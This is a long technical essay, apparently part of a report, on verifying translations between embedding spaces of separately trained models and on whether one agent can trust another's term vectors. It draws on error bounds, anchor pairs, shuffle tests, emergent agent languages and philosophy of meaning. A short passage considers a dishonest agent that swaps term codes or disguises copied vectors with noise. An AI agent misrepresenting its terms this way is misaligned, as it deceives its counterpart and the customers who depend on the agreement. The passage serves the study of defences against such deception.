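Labelled items can be combined into mismatched pairs to estimate how often a threshold would accept a false match, but the estimate can be unreliable because pairs that share an item are not independent. A hundred items known to be different from one another form 4,950 pairs, and each item appears in 99 of them, so a single hub raises many of the similarity scores at once. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) demonstrates the problem on image embeddings, where the task is to decide whether two pictures show the same thing. The actual false-accept rate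 reached 2.87 times the intended one, and a confidence bound that should have failed in 5 percent of calibration samples failed in up to 55 percent.

Khazem ranks the new pair among all the pairs that can be formed from its two items and the labelled ones. With 100 labelled items there are 5,151 such pairs, so accepting a new pair only when it ranks first keeps the false-accept rate at or below 1 in 5,151. Splitting the labelled items into 50 separate pairs and accepting a new pair only when it scores above all 50 would only guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 51. Scoring pairs with a symmetric form of CSLS instead of plain similarity raised the share of true matches accepted by up to 4.3 times.

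This guarantee doesn't transfer directly to embedding translation. It assumes that both items in a pair come from the same process as the labelled ones, but here only one vector has passed through a map. It also covers one pair at a time, while a lookup compares each term with the whole target list. With 8,192 candidates, a false-accept rate of 1 in 5,151 would let through about 1.6 wrong candidates per term on average. A lookup threshold therefore has to be calibrated on the best score from a full list, and raised if the list grows.

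## What a few known pairs or other outside evidence adds

Labelled terms can test a whole map as well as set a threshold for single terms. An anchor pair is a ground-truth pair from an outside source, and it can be used to test or fix a map. To test the map, one translates the pair's source vector and checks whether the target vector nearest the result is the true counterpart.

With 8,192 candidates, a map unrelated to the truth has a 1 in 8,192 chance of passing this test. Hubs don't change that. Even a map that sends every source vector to the same hub gets exactly one translation right, so a randomly drawn pair has the same chance of passing.

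One success is therefore strong evidence against total failure. With 8,192 candidates, a map with 90 percent accuracy is about 7,400 times as likely to pass as an unrelated one. Only six of Hoshen and Wolf's 500 runs converged for English and Arabic. If those six were 90 percent accurate and the others were unrelated to the truth, one success on this test would raise the probability that a randomly chosen run is good from 1.2 percent to about 99 percent.

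The same success is only weak evidence about the error rate, because a map with 90 percent accuracy is only 1.8 times as likely to pass as one with 50 percent. A near miss is also evidence against an unrelated map. Under such a map, every rank from 1 to 8,192 is equally likely, so the true counterpart lands in the top 80 only about 1 percent of the time.

### Bounding the error rate

Estimating the error rate takes more pairs. If a map mistranslates a fraction e of all terms, the probability that it gets n randomly drawn pairs right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of e at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

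e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. The table gives exact bounds, including for tests with one or two errors.

| Pairs tested | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Getting the bound below 5 percent requires 59 pairs without an error. The bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates or on how the map was trained, and it holds even if the spaces are symmetric. For the four evenly spaced terms, the 90-degree rotation gets the same internal scores as the right map, but it fails on the first pair.

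The bound is still an average over terms, so it doesn't show whether *refund* is one of the errors.

### Why the pairs must be random and unused

The bound applies only to the population from which the pairs were drawn. Suppose a map translates the 10,000 most frequent words perfectly but gets half of the other 190,000 wrong. A test on 300 frequent words would find no errors and suggest an error rate below 1 percent, when the true rate across all 200,000 words is 47.5 percent. The available pairs are rarely a random sample, since they tend to be names, numerals or words with the same spelling in both languages. If an agent uses some terms far more often than others, drawing pairs in proportion to use makes the bound cover errors per message instead of errors per term.

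Pairs used in training make an even worse test, because a map can fit a few pairs closely even if they are all false. In high-dimensional spaces, a few vectors pointing in random directions are nearly at right angles to one another. Any 30 source vectors then form almost the same arrangement as any 30 target vectors, so an orthogonal map can carry one set almost exactly onto the other. With 768 coordinates and evenly scattered directions, the Procrustes map fitted to 30 false pairs would give those pairs an average cosine of about 0.99.

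Using the pairs to select a map also weakens the evidence they provide. If someone trains 500 maps, tests each on the same 30 pairs and keeps one with a perfect score, that score may be due to luck. The correction is to replace the 3 in the approximation with the natural logarithm of 20 × 500, which is about 9.2. The exact bound then rises from 9.5 to about 26 percent. Choosing the map by an internal score and saving the pairs for a single final test avoids this correction.

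### How many pairs fix an orthogonal map

Without other information, determining an orthogonal map in d dimensions takes d pairs whose source vectors are linearly independent. With only d − 1 such pairs, one direction is at right angles to all the source vectors, and reversing it gives a second map that fits equally well. In 768 dimensions, an orthogonal map has 294,528 free parameters, and 30 exact pairs leave 271,953 of them undetermined.

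The four evenly spaced terms illustrate the count in two dimensions. Knowing that *buy* means *buy* rules out six of the eight maps that fit. The reflection that swaps *sell* and *refund* still fits, because it leaves *buy* in place. Learning the counterpart of *ship* doesn't help, since *ship* lies directly opposite *buy* and so isn't independent of it. Learning the counterpart of *sell* rules out the reflection and leaves only one map.

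Far fewer pairs than the vectors have coordinates are often enough. Word vectors commonly have 300 coordinates, but *Weakly-Supervised Concept-based Adversarial Learning for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings* (Wang, Henderson and Merlo, 2019) cites an earlier method that gave competitive results starting from 25 word pairs or even a list of numerals. That method fits a rough map to the first pairs, takes new pairs from the map's translations and repeats. In another study the paper cites, ten pairs produced a coarse map that worked well for labelling parts of speech but not for translating words. *SOTAlign* (2026) also starts with a linear map fitted on a few pairs, then uses it as a teacher when training the full model.

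These methods need fewer pairs because they also use information in the unpaired vectors. Suppose B's cloud is an exact rotation or reflection of A's, and each cloud varies by a different amount along each of its d main directions. The right map must then send A's direction of greatest variation to B's, the second greatest to the second greatest, and so on. Only the sign of each direction is unknown, which leaves 2^d possible maps. One pair determines all the signs if its vector has a nonzero component along every direction. Real embeddings meet these conditions only roughly. Many of their directions vary by nearly equal amounts, so their order is unreliable and one pair won't be enough.

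*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) analyses a case where this shortcut fails completely. Two models have embeddings that agree up to a rotation and are whitened, meaning that they have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. Every rotation of a whitened set is also whitened, so the means and covariances of unpaired data can't identify the right rotation, but d independent pairs are enough to do so.

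Subtler features of the clouds may still reveal the rotation. Balestriero and LeCun aligned a text model with an image model without any pairs and used the result to classify images into 100 classes. The right class was among the top five for 64 percent of the images, compared with 5 percent expected by chance and at most 56 percent in earlier results for language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

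If the unpaired data have narrowed the choice to a few rival maps, one should check pairs on which those maps disagree. In the original shop example, the five runs produced the right map and two wrong ones, a rotation and a reflection. Knowing the true counterpart of *buy* rules out both wrong maps, while knowing that of *sell* rules out only the rotation. Choosing pairs at random can be very inefficient. If two maps for 1,000 terms differ only in swapping two terms, one would have to check 777 random terms for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the two. But deliberately chosen pairs don't give a valid estimate of the overall error rate.

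### One anchor pair and a sparse map

Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single anchor pair can be enough even for a nonlinear map, if the map is sparse in a particular sense. They assume that a smooth, invertible function maps source vectors to target vectors. The entry in row i and column k of the function's Jacobian matrix is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate k, so a zero means that the input coordinate has no effect on that output coordinate.

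The theorem requires that, for every input coordinate k, some group of output coordinates has k as its only shared input. For instance, if one output depends on inputs 1 and 2 and another depends on inputs 1 and 3, only input 1 affects both. The theorem also requires a technical condition on how the Jacobian varies across the space. The method picks the map whose Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries among all invertible maps that reproduce the target distribution and translate the anchor correctly. If the anchor is drawn at random, this map is the true one with probability 1.

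The proof has three steps:

1. An earlier theorem about separating mixed signals shows that the sparsest map can differ from the true one only by reordering the source coordinates and transforming each of them separately.
2. Matching the distribution restricts those transformations. A smooth function that preserves the distribution of a single coordinate either leaves every value alone or reverses their order, as in the reflection of a normal distribution about its mean. With D coordinates, at most 2^D × D! candidates remain.
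3. A reversal leaves only one value of its coordinate in place, and a reordering moves every vector except for a set with probability zero. A random anchor therefore contradicts every candidate but the true one.

In two dimensions the formula gives eight candidates, the same as the number of maps for the four evenly spaced terms. One known pair wasn't enough to identify the right map there, because each of the four terms lies on the axis of a reflection that leaves it in place. The theorem assumes a continuous distribution, where a random vector has zero probability of lying exactly on an axis, but a vocabulary is finite, so some of its terms may lie on one. A term close to an axis is also a poor anchor, because the reflection moves it only slightly and ordinary differences between the models can hide that movement. Shrestha and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover inexact anchors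 or limited data.

They tested the method on images. One task was to rotate each handwritten digit by 90 degrees, given one anchor pair. The table shows the root-mean-square error per pixel.

| Training | Translation error |
|---|---|
| Matching the distribution only | 0.50 |
| With the sparsity penalty | 0.63 |
| With the anchor pair | 0.65 |
| With both | 0.20 |

The anchor pair reduced the error only when combined with the sparsity penalty. CycleGAN had an error of 0.60, and DIMENSION, an earlier method that requires the class of every digit, had an error of 0.35. In five further trials with different anchors and shorter training, the average error was 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters little, though five trials on one task are limited evidence.

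Turning outlines into rotated photographs of shoes took more pairs. LPIPS, which compares images using a trained vision network and is better when lower, fell from 0.400 with one pair to 0.390 with two, 0.379 with five and 0.320 with ten. DIMENSION scored 0.29 using the type of every shoe, and CycleGAN scored 0.65. Shrestha and colleagues say that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for images of 128 by 128 pixels. The method needs more than one pair because real images satisfy the assumptions only approximately and training doesn't find the exact optimum.

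### Whether embedding maps are sparse

Sparsity is plausible for images because an output pixel often depends on only a few input pixels. Embedding coordinates usually have no such local meaning. Training leaves each model's axes largely arbitrary, so a map between two models will generally mix all the coordinates.

The Jacobian of a linear map is its matrix W. If W has no zeros, every output depends on every input, so no group of outputs has exactly one input in common. The sparsity condition then fails for every coordinate.

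The technical condition excludes even most sparse linear maps. For each output coordinate, the Jacobian's row must point in enough different directions across the space to span all the inputs that affect that output. A linear map has the same Jacobian everywhere, so each row gives only one direction. It can therefore meet the condition only if each output depends on a single input, that is, if the map only reorders and rescales the coordinates. So the theorem does not cover an ordinary rotation between embedding spaces.

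The method may still work outside the conditions of the theorem. Shrestha and colleagues also used a single linear layer to translate between measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility in lung cancer cells. A single anchor pair helped meaningfully only when they used the sparsity penalty. But these coordinates describe particular genes or stretches of DNA, so there is a biological reason to expect sparse links between them, and that reason doesn't apply to two text models.

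Shrestha and colleagues mention that an orthogonal Jacobian could replace sparsity in the first step of the proof, as could other conditions. This one sounds better suited to rotations, but they leave the details to future work. Until there is a theorem for that case, translating one anchor pair correctly is good evidence against an unrelated map, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the map is right.

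### Titles of matching articles

Looser evidence than a list of word pairs can also help. Wang and colleagues use Wikipedia articles on the same concept in two languages. These articles tend to contain many words with related meanings, though they are not translations of each other. The training resembles the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues but adds a second discriminator, which compares words from matching articles and also receives the vector of the article's title in the target language.

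To select a model, Wang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between the titles of matching articles in the two languages. If a title had several words, they averaged its word vectors. They also tried comparing the average vectors of the ten most frequent words in each article. Both measures correlated well with translation accuracy in their plots, but the paper doesn't give a correlation coefficient.

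Title similarity avoids the main weakness of the mean cosine criterion because Wikipedia's links fix the pairs, so the map can't raise the score by changing which vectors are compared. It still has no natural threshold for a good translation, since a mean shared by all vectors also raises the score. It is also not an independent check here, because the target titles were used in training.

The table shows the average percentage of words that three methods translated correctly after refinement. Wang and colleagues classed German, Spanish, French and Italian as similar to English, and Finnish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese as distant.

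| Languages paired with English | No outside evidence | Matching articles | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 78.3 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Distant | 33.2 | 49.1 | 49.5 |

Matching articles made almost no difference for similar languages, where training without pairs already worked. For distant languages, they worked about as well as a 5,000-word dictionary. The figures don't show how much of the benefit came from better training and how much from better selection. The tests also used many articles, with about 10,000 pairs for Turkish and up to 170,000 for Finnish, although the gains in a test on Chinese slowed after 2,500 pairs.

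Someone with this many articles could keep 300 single-word titles out of training and count how many the finished map translates correctly. The titles would then provide a proper test, with the error bound given earlier, instead of just a selection signal. The bound would apply only to words that occur as titles, which are mostly nouns and names.

### Whether translations make sense in order

The order of messages is another source of evidence, and it requires no pairs at all. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a shuffle test for translations from languages that nobody understands, such as the calls of whales. It has four steps:

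1. Divide the source into segments, such as paragraphs or turns in a conversation.
2. Translate each segment separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Put the translated segments in their original order and in a random order, and ask a judge which version is more coherent.
4. Repeat with other random orders and record how often the original order wins.

If the translator invents fluent text unrelated to the source, the original order should win only about half the time, because nothing connects one invented segment to the next. A win rate well above 0.5 is evidence that some of the meaning has survived. Two unpaired sets of vectors contain no information about order, so this test can detect some measure-preserving automorphisms that no internal score can.

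Paradise and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 as the judge. They first checked that it could recognise the original order of paragraphs in 100 untranslated English Wikipedia articles. It was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the older GPT-3.5. For the main test, they compared each translation with ten random orders. They made each comparison twice, swapping which version came first, because some models tended to prefer the first option.

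The test covered 15 language models translating 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little online text. A separate model, GPT-4, scored each translation against the English article on the same subject. A repeat of the experiment used sentences as segments and ten artificial languages that GPT-5 had constructed to be unlike human ones. The table shows the correlation between the shuffle score and the reference score.

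| Scores compared | Wikipedia articles | Constructed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for each translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averages for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Individual translations | 0.54 | not reported |

The averages show that the test can rank translators whose quality differs widely, here from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The last row, where the relationship is much weaker, is closer to the situation of someone with one map and a few texts. Paradise and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to noise, because the English articles are not exact translations and ten random orders give only a rough score. The results for constructed languages need more caution because GPT-5 created the languages, was one of the translators and judged the order.

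A correct translation can get a low score. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", a conversation that makes equal sense in any order, so even a perfect translator would score 0.5. A high score can also be misleading. If each segment began with a number and the numbers increased, a translator that got only the numbers right could score 1.

The test also requires a judge who knows the target language and how its texts normally develop. For embeddings, someone must first convert the translated vectors into text or into target terms the judge understands. The source must also be a sequence, so a bare list of terms won't work.

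In the original shop example, a log of A's orders might read *buy*, *ship*, *refund*. The reflection that swaps *buy* and *ship* turns this into *ship*, *buy*, *refund*, and a judge familiar with shops would probably prefer a different sequence. But if a map swapped the names of two similar products throughout the log, the log would be just as plausible, and the test would miss the error.

Paradise and colleagues also argue that observing animals can replace much of the interaction with them, such as playing them recordings. In their model, each experiment reveals at most one bit about the right translator, and one experiment takes as many resources as 2,400 observations. With a quarter of the resources, learning from observations gives a loss within about 0.05 of the loss from experiments. The loss can be the shuffle score itself, so the result guarantees a plausible order but not a correct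 translation.

A ground-truth pair supplies 13 bits of information when it identifies one counterpart among 8,192 equally likely candidates. If both models can embed the same text, obtaining a pair may only require sending that text to both.

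## Whether an agent could confirm another agent's terms this way

Two agents can't always embed the same text with both of their models. Suppose agent A has its model's vectors for its own terms, and agent B has sent it a list of vectors from a different model, each with a code number that B uses in its messages. A has no text that both models have embedded, and it can't query B's model. Before accepting an order, A has to decide whether B's code 17 means what A means by *refund*.

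A needs to know whether vector 17 represents the same word as its own vector for *refund*, which top-1 accuracy measures, and whether B acts on the word the same way A does. B's model may have learned "refund" from much the same text as A's, while B follows a shop rule that gives refunds as store credit. The two vectors would then be true counterparts, but a customer who expects cash would get store credit.

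### What A has to assume

Internal scores can settle the matter for A only if four assumptions hold:

1. Both models learned from similar data, with a similar training objective.
2. The two sets of terms cover the same things in roughly the same proportions.
3. B reported its vectors honestly and attached each one to the right code.
4. B acts on its terms in the way their vectors suggest.

The conjecture by Jha and colleagues covers only networks that share an objective and a kind of data, and their weak results with CLIP show that translation can be unreliable outside those limits. Their experiments also made the data condition easy to meet, since both training sets came from a single collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. Even the attacker they imagine knows that the stolen vectors represent text and knows its language.

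A can't check B's honesty from the vectors. If B swaps the codes for *buy* and *ship*, the set of vectors stays the same. A will train the same map and compute the same scores, then ship goods when B asks to buy them. An honest mistake, such as sorting the codes without sorting the vectors, causes the same problem.

A dishonest B that had seen A's vectors could also rotate them and send them back with any codes it chose. The best map would then fit perfectly, with a mean cosine of 1 and no structural mismatch. Separately trained models never agree that closely, so a perfect fit should make A suspicious, but B could hide this by adding a little noise.

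### The case for trusting the geometry

Jha and colleagues start from the idea that meaning belongs to the text, so two good models that embed the same text should encode the same meaning, even though their coordinates differ. They call this conjecture the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after an earlier proposal that large vision models converge on one representation. They consider the near-perfect matches between text models compelling evidence for it, and think better training methods should improve the matches further.

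A supporter can also argue that symmetry is less of a worry with thousands of texts, because texts at irregular distances from each other are unlikely to be as interchangeable as four evenly spaced terms. Dar's maps are highly accurate in every direction, which suggests that good alternative maps are rare for general text.

Jha and colleagues also checked whether translated vectors keep enough meaning to be useful. They translated embeddings of tweets, embedded the names of 19 topics with the target model, and picked the topic closest to each translated vector. This method chose a correct topic for 24 to 37 percent of tweets when the two models had different underlying networks. The target models' own vectors did about as well, at 24 to 34 percent, so translation lost very little of the information that this test uses.

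Translation worked less well on medical records. The candidates were 2,673 descriptions of diseases, and a record counted as a success if any of the ten closest descriptions was right. Translations between models with different underlying networks succeeded for 9 to 36 percent of records, compared with 76 to 100 percent for the target models' own vectors. Translating vectors from GTR to E5 was no better than leaving them untranslated. Jha and colleagues stress that some meaning survived, even for a disease that never appeared in the training data. But the terms of a business agreement are probably more like the medical records than the tweets, because they come from one trade and small differences between them matter.

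### The case that relations don't fix reference

In 1960, W. V. Quine raised a similar doubt about translating human languages. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage of a rabbit's life, because all of these are present at once. The linguist could make any of these readings fit what the speakers say by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that incompatible translations can fit all the possible evidence, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of translation.

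A has less evidence than Quine's linguist, who can at least see the rabbits, because A can see only how B's terms are arranged relative to one another.

That arrangement is central to the philosopher Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, in which a concept is a region in a many-dimensional space and closeness represents similarity of meaning. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that similarity can't substitute for sameness. Imitation diamonds are made to resemble diamonds, but buyers care which they get. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without. Unlike identical things, similar things are alike only in some respects, and it can matter which ones.

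This objection applies directly to cosine similarity, which combines every respect in which two texts are alike into a single number. The vectors for a cash refund and for store credit would both reflect customers, complaints and returned goods, so the one difference that matters to the customer might hardly affect the score.

Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity gets lost when terms are combined or passed on. Cats resemble leopards, and leopards resemble explosions in being dangerous, but cats don't resemble explosions. In a chain of agents, A's *refund* might match B's *store credit*, which might match C's *gift card*, although A would never accept a gift card as a refund.

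Fodor and Lepore's other challenge, which they named the collateral information problem, is that people know different things. Your concept of Nebraska may include its distance from Guadalajara, while someone else has never heard of Guadalajara. If concepts are positions in a space, and two people's spaces have different dimensions, it isn't clear how to compare the positions. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses this objection.

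### A reply by measurement

Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell offered an answer to that challenge. They trained small neural networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They used four different encodings of the samples and gave the networks between 1 and 10 hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. They then measured the distance between the hidden activity for every two samples and ranked the 196,251 pairs from closest to furthest apart. Networks with at least three hidden units produced very similar rankings, so two networks could organise colours in the same way without having the same number of dimensions.

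Churchland called this a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore reply that he has confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a network's activity are neurons, while the dimensions of a space of meanings are properties such as hardness or weight, so similar patterns of activity don't guarantee similar meanings. They imagine someone who thinks of rocks only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Someone else agrees on all three dimensions but also believes that rocks are alive. It would be odd to say that the two people have the same concept of a rock.

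The rock example is a stronger objection to Churchland's account than to the measurement, because a network that treated rocks as alive would probably place them closer to animals, which would change the ranking of distances. The objection still applies to differences that leave the distances nearly unchanged, such as the one between cash and store credit.

Laakso and Cottrell also had two advantages that A lacks. First, they presented the same 627 samples to every network, so they knew which patterns corresponded across networks and were in effect measuring structural fit under the true pairing. A has to find the pairing from the distances and then treat the good fit as evidence for it. Second, they had trained every network to produce the same five colour names, so the outputs already had a common meaning.

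Researchers who compare brains with artificial networks face a related difficulty. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues examine how these comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms behind similar representations. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure similarity, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods".

### Where the two sides part

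Neither side of this debate needs to claim that distances alone determine what a term refers to. Fodor and Lepore say Churchland came to explain the meaning of the dimensions by causal links between representations and things in the world. They don't object to such links, but they ask why the links shouldn't explain the meaning of every term. If a link to red things gives the redness dimension its meaning, a link to dogs could give the concept of a dog its meaning, and the concept's position in the space would add nothing to that meaning.

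The disagreement is therefore about what relations among terms contribute once the terms are linked to the world. A doesn't need to resolve it, because on either view B's terms refer to things partly through B's connections to its surroundings, and a list of vectors doesn't include those connections.

This also explains why matching embeddings works so well for ordinary text. People had already settled what "horse" refers to before either model was trained. If both models learned from human writing, finding the vector for the same word usually identifies the right referent too. The exceptions are words an agent uses in its own way, such as B's "refund", and terms agents invented.

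### Translating languages that agents invented

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), Levy, Paradise and colleagues tried to translate such invented terms into English without any pairs. Agents developed the languages by playing a guessing game. One agent, the Sender, gets a photograph and sends a message of six symbols drawn from a set of 64. Another, the Receiver, gets the message and has to pick the Sender's photograph out of ten. Training improves the Receiver's picks, but nobody tells the agents what any symbol should mean.

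The game had four versions, which differed in the nine wrong photographs. The random version used any photographs from the collection, and the inter-category version took one from each of nine categories other than the Sender's. If the Sender's photograph showed a giraffe, the supercategory version used photographs of related things, such as other animals, and the category version used only other photographs containing giraffes.

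To translate the agents' messages, Levy and colleagues further trained an English pre-trained language model on those messages. They refined it by translating back and forth between the messages and English captions. The captions came from the same collection of photographs that the agents used, so the messages and captions were about the same things.

In the results table, BLEU runs from 0 to 100. The CLIP score is the CLIP model's estimate of how well an English translation fits the photograph.

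| Game | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU of translation | CLIP score of translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The translations contain some information about the photographs, since those made from untrained agents' messages scored almost zero on BLEU. But they are still poor, with CLIP scores only 18 to 29 percent of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human captions' score of 0.29. Levy and colleagues found that the translations usually named the main objects but missed details, and sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a mouse. The BLEU scores look less bad when compared with the same method's score of 5.65 from Chinese to English, although it had far fewer Chinese captions to learn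 from.

Nobody could compare the translations with correct ones, because the messages have no official English versions. Levy and colleagues instead scored each translation against the five captions people had written for its photograph and kept the best score. A faithful translation could still score badly, because a caption describes the photograph, while a message only has to distinguish it from nine others. More importantly for A, the evaluation depended on knowing which photograph each message was about, although the training had used no such pairs.

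Accuracy in the game was a poor predictor of translation quality. The random game had the highest accuracy but the second-lowest BLEU score, while the category game had the lowest accuracy but the second-highest BLEU score. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents in the category game relied on simple features such as camera angle, background or object size, which needed fewer distinct symbols.

Levy and colleagues also compared languages that came from the same game but different random seeds. How well a photograph translated from one language had almost no correlation with how well it translated from another, and they conclude that each run produced its own language. Noise in the scores may explain part of this, since a match with a short caption depends heavily on its wording. But the result still gives reason to doubt that similar training produces similar terms, because these agents had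 the same design and the same photographs, and each Sender even shared its image network with its Receiver. Models may represent a giraffe in similar ways and still use different symbols for it.

### What joint use can reveal

Levy and colleagues propose testing a translation by translating a message into English and back, then having the Receiver judge how much of the original detail survived. A translation that consistently swaps two meanings would pass this test, because translating back undoes the error. If the message for a giraffe becomes "a zebra" in English and then the message for a giraffe again, the Receiver will still pick the giraffe. A better test would give the English translation to someone who doesn't know the agents' language and ask them to pick the photograph. That person would pick a zebra, which exposes the error.

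A few rounds of such a test can be strong evidence. With ten photographs, an unrelated translation leads to the right choice 10 percent of the time. Suppose a correct translation does so 80 percent of the time, about as often as the Receiver succeeded in the random game. Each success then multiplies the odds that the translation is correct rather than unrelated by 8, so three multiply them by 512. A failure divides the odds by only 4.5, which is far from proof of an error, since even trained partners failed in about one game in five.

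A success is stronger evidence when the alternatives are closer to the right answer. A translation that conveys only "animal" is enough to pick out a photograph of a giraffe from photographs of a fire hydrant and a car, but not from photographs of other giraffes. Similarly, A can't use a trial refund to distinguish cash from store credit unless A checks where the money went.

Joint use can also provide pairs for training. Levy and colleagues describe earlier work that collected agents' messages and English descriptions from the same games or for the same images. Whenever A and B both describe the same situation, A's term and B's code for it form a pair.

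Agents can learn about each other's terms even from the order of a conversation, if both know its rules. Atencia and Schorlemmer, and later Chocron and Schorlemmer, have worked on agents that align their vocabularies through interaction. Suppose A thinks code 17 is equally likely to mean *buy* or *ship*, and the rules require every order to open with *buy*. B follows the rules nine times in ten and otherwise opens with *ship*. If B opens with code 17, the odds are nine to one that it means *buy*.

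This kind of evidence can expose errors that geometry can't. Trial orders would show if a map had rotated the four evenly spaced terms. They would also show if B had swapped two codes or gave refunds as store credit, provided B behaved in the trials as it would later.

When an order fails, any term in the message could be the wrong one. If A can split the terms between orders, it can test half of the remaining candidates at a time. Four trials are then enough to find one bad term among ten, provided the responses are reliable.

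Two agents can use a term successfully and still mean different things by it. If one identifies giraffes by their shape and the other by the dry grass around them, they will agree until they see a giraffe in a zoo. Quine's alternative meanings for "rabbit", such as "attached rabbit parts", would pass any number of trials, since delivering a rabbit always delivers its attached parts too. That indeterminacy doesn't matter to a shop because it never affects what arrives.

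### An agreement with ten terms

Suppose A and B are about to sign an agreement that contains ten terms. If each translation is right with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole agreement is right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Almost one in five such agreements would contain at least one wrong term. For the whole agreement to be right with probability 0.95, each term would have to be right with probability 0.995.

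Errors in a map often occur together, so independence is only a convenient assumption. If the ten terms are either all correct or all wrong, the agreement is correct with probability 0.98, but a failure affects every term. No matter how the errors are related, this probability is at least 0.80, because the ten terms' 0.02 chances of error add up to 0.20.

Whether 0.82 is good enough depends on the cost of an error. If A earns 1,000 dollars from a correct agreement, signing is worthwhile on average only if A would lose less than about 4,500 dollars from one with an error.

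A can't get the figure of 0.98 from internal scores. Jha and colleagues' map from GTR to E5 was 84 percent accurate, and at that rate all ten terms of an agreement would be right only 17 percent of the time. On medical records, where the same map's accuracy collapsed but its average cosine hardly changed, the chance would be practically zero.

The table lists the checks in the order A would probably make them, least demanding first, on the assumption that A passes each one.

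| Check | Result | What A may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Several training runs, compared with random maps | The best runs agree and score far above random maps | The two sets of vectors have similar geometry, and training tends to find this map |
| Search for a rival map | No different map fits nearly as well | The search found no good alternative |
| Single-term checks | All ten terms have close, stable matches with clear margins | None of the ten looks doubtful, assuming the map as a whole is right |
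| 59 randomly chosen anchor pairs | No errors | With 95 percent confidence, the map mistranslates less than 5 percent of terms from the same population |
| Shared texts for the ten terms | Every proposed match is right | Each of B's ten vectors represents the same text as A's |
| Trial orders | B responds as A expects | A and B use the terms alike in the situations they tried |

The first three checks don't give A a probability that the agreement is right. The anchor pairs do, but it is lower than A might hope. If the error rate were 5 percent, ten independent terms would all be correct only 60 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 2 percent, A would need 149 pairs without an error. The result would apply to the ten terms only if they were typical of the terms tested.

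Checking the ten terms directly takes far fewer pairs and, at least for this agreement, removes the need for a translation map. If even ten are too many to check, A should start with the terms that could cost it the most. Suppose mistakes in three of them, say *refund*, *price* and *cancel*, could lead to large losses, and A confirms those three with shared texts and small trial orders. The probability that the whole agreement is right rises only from 0.82 to 0.87, but any remaining error is in one of the other seven terms, where a mistake would cost little.
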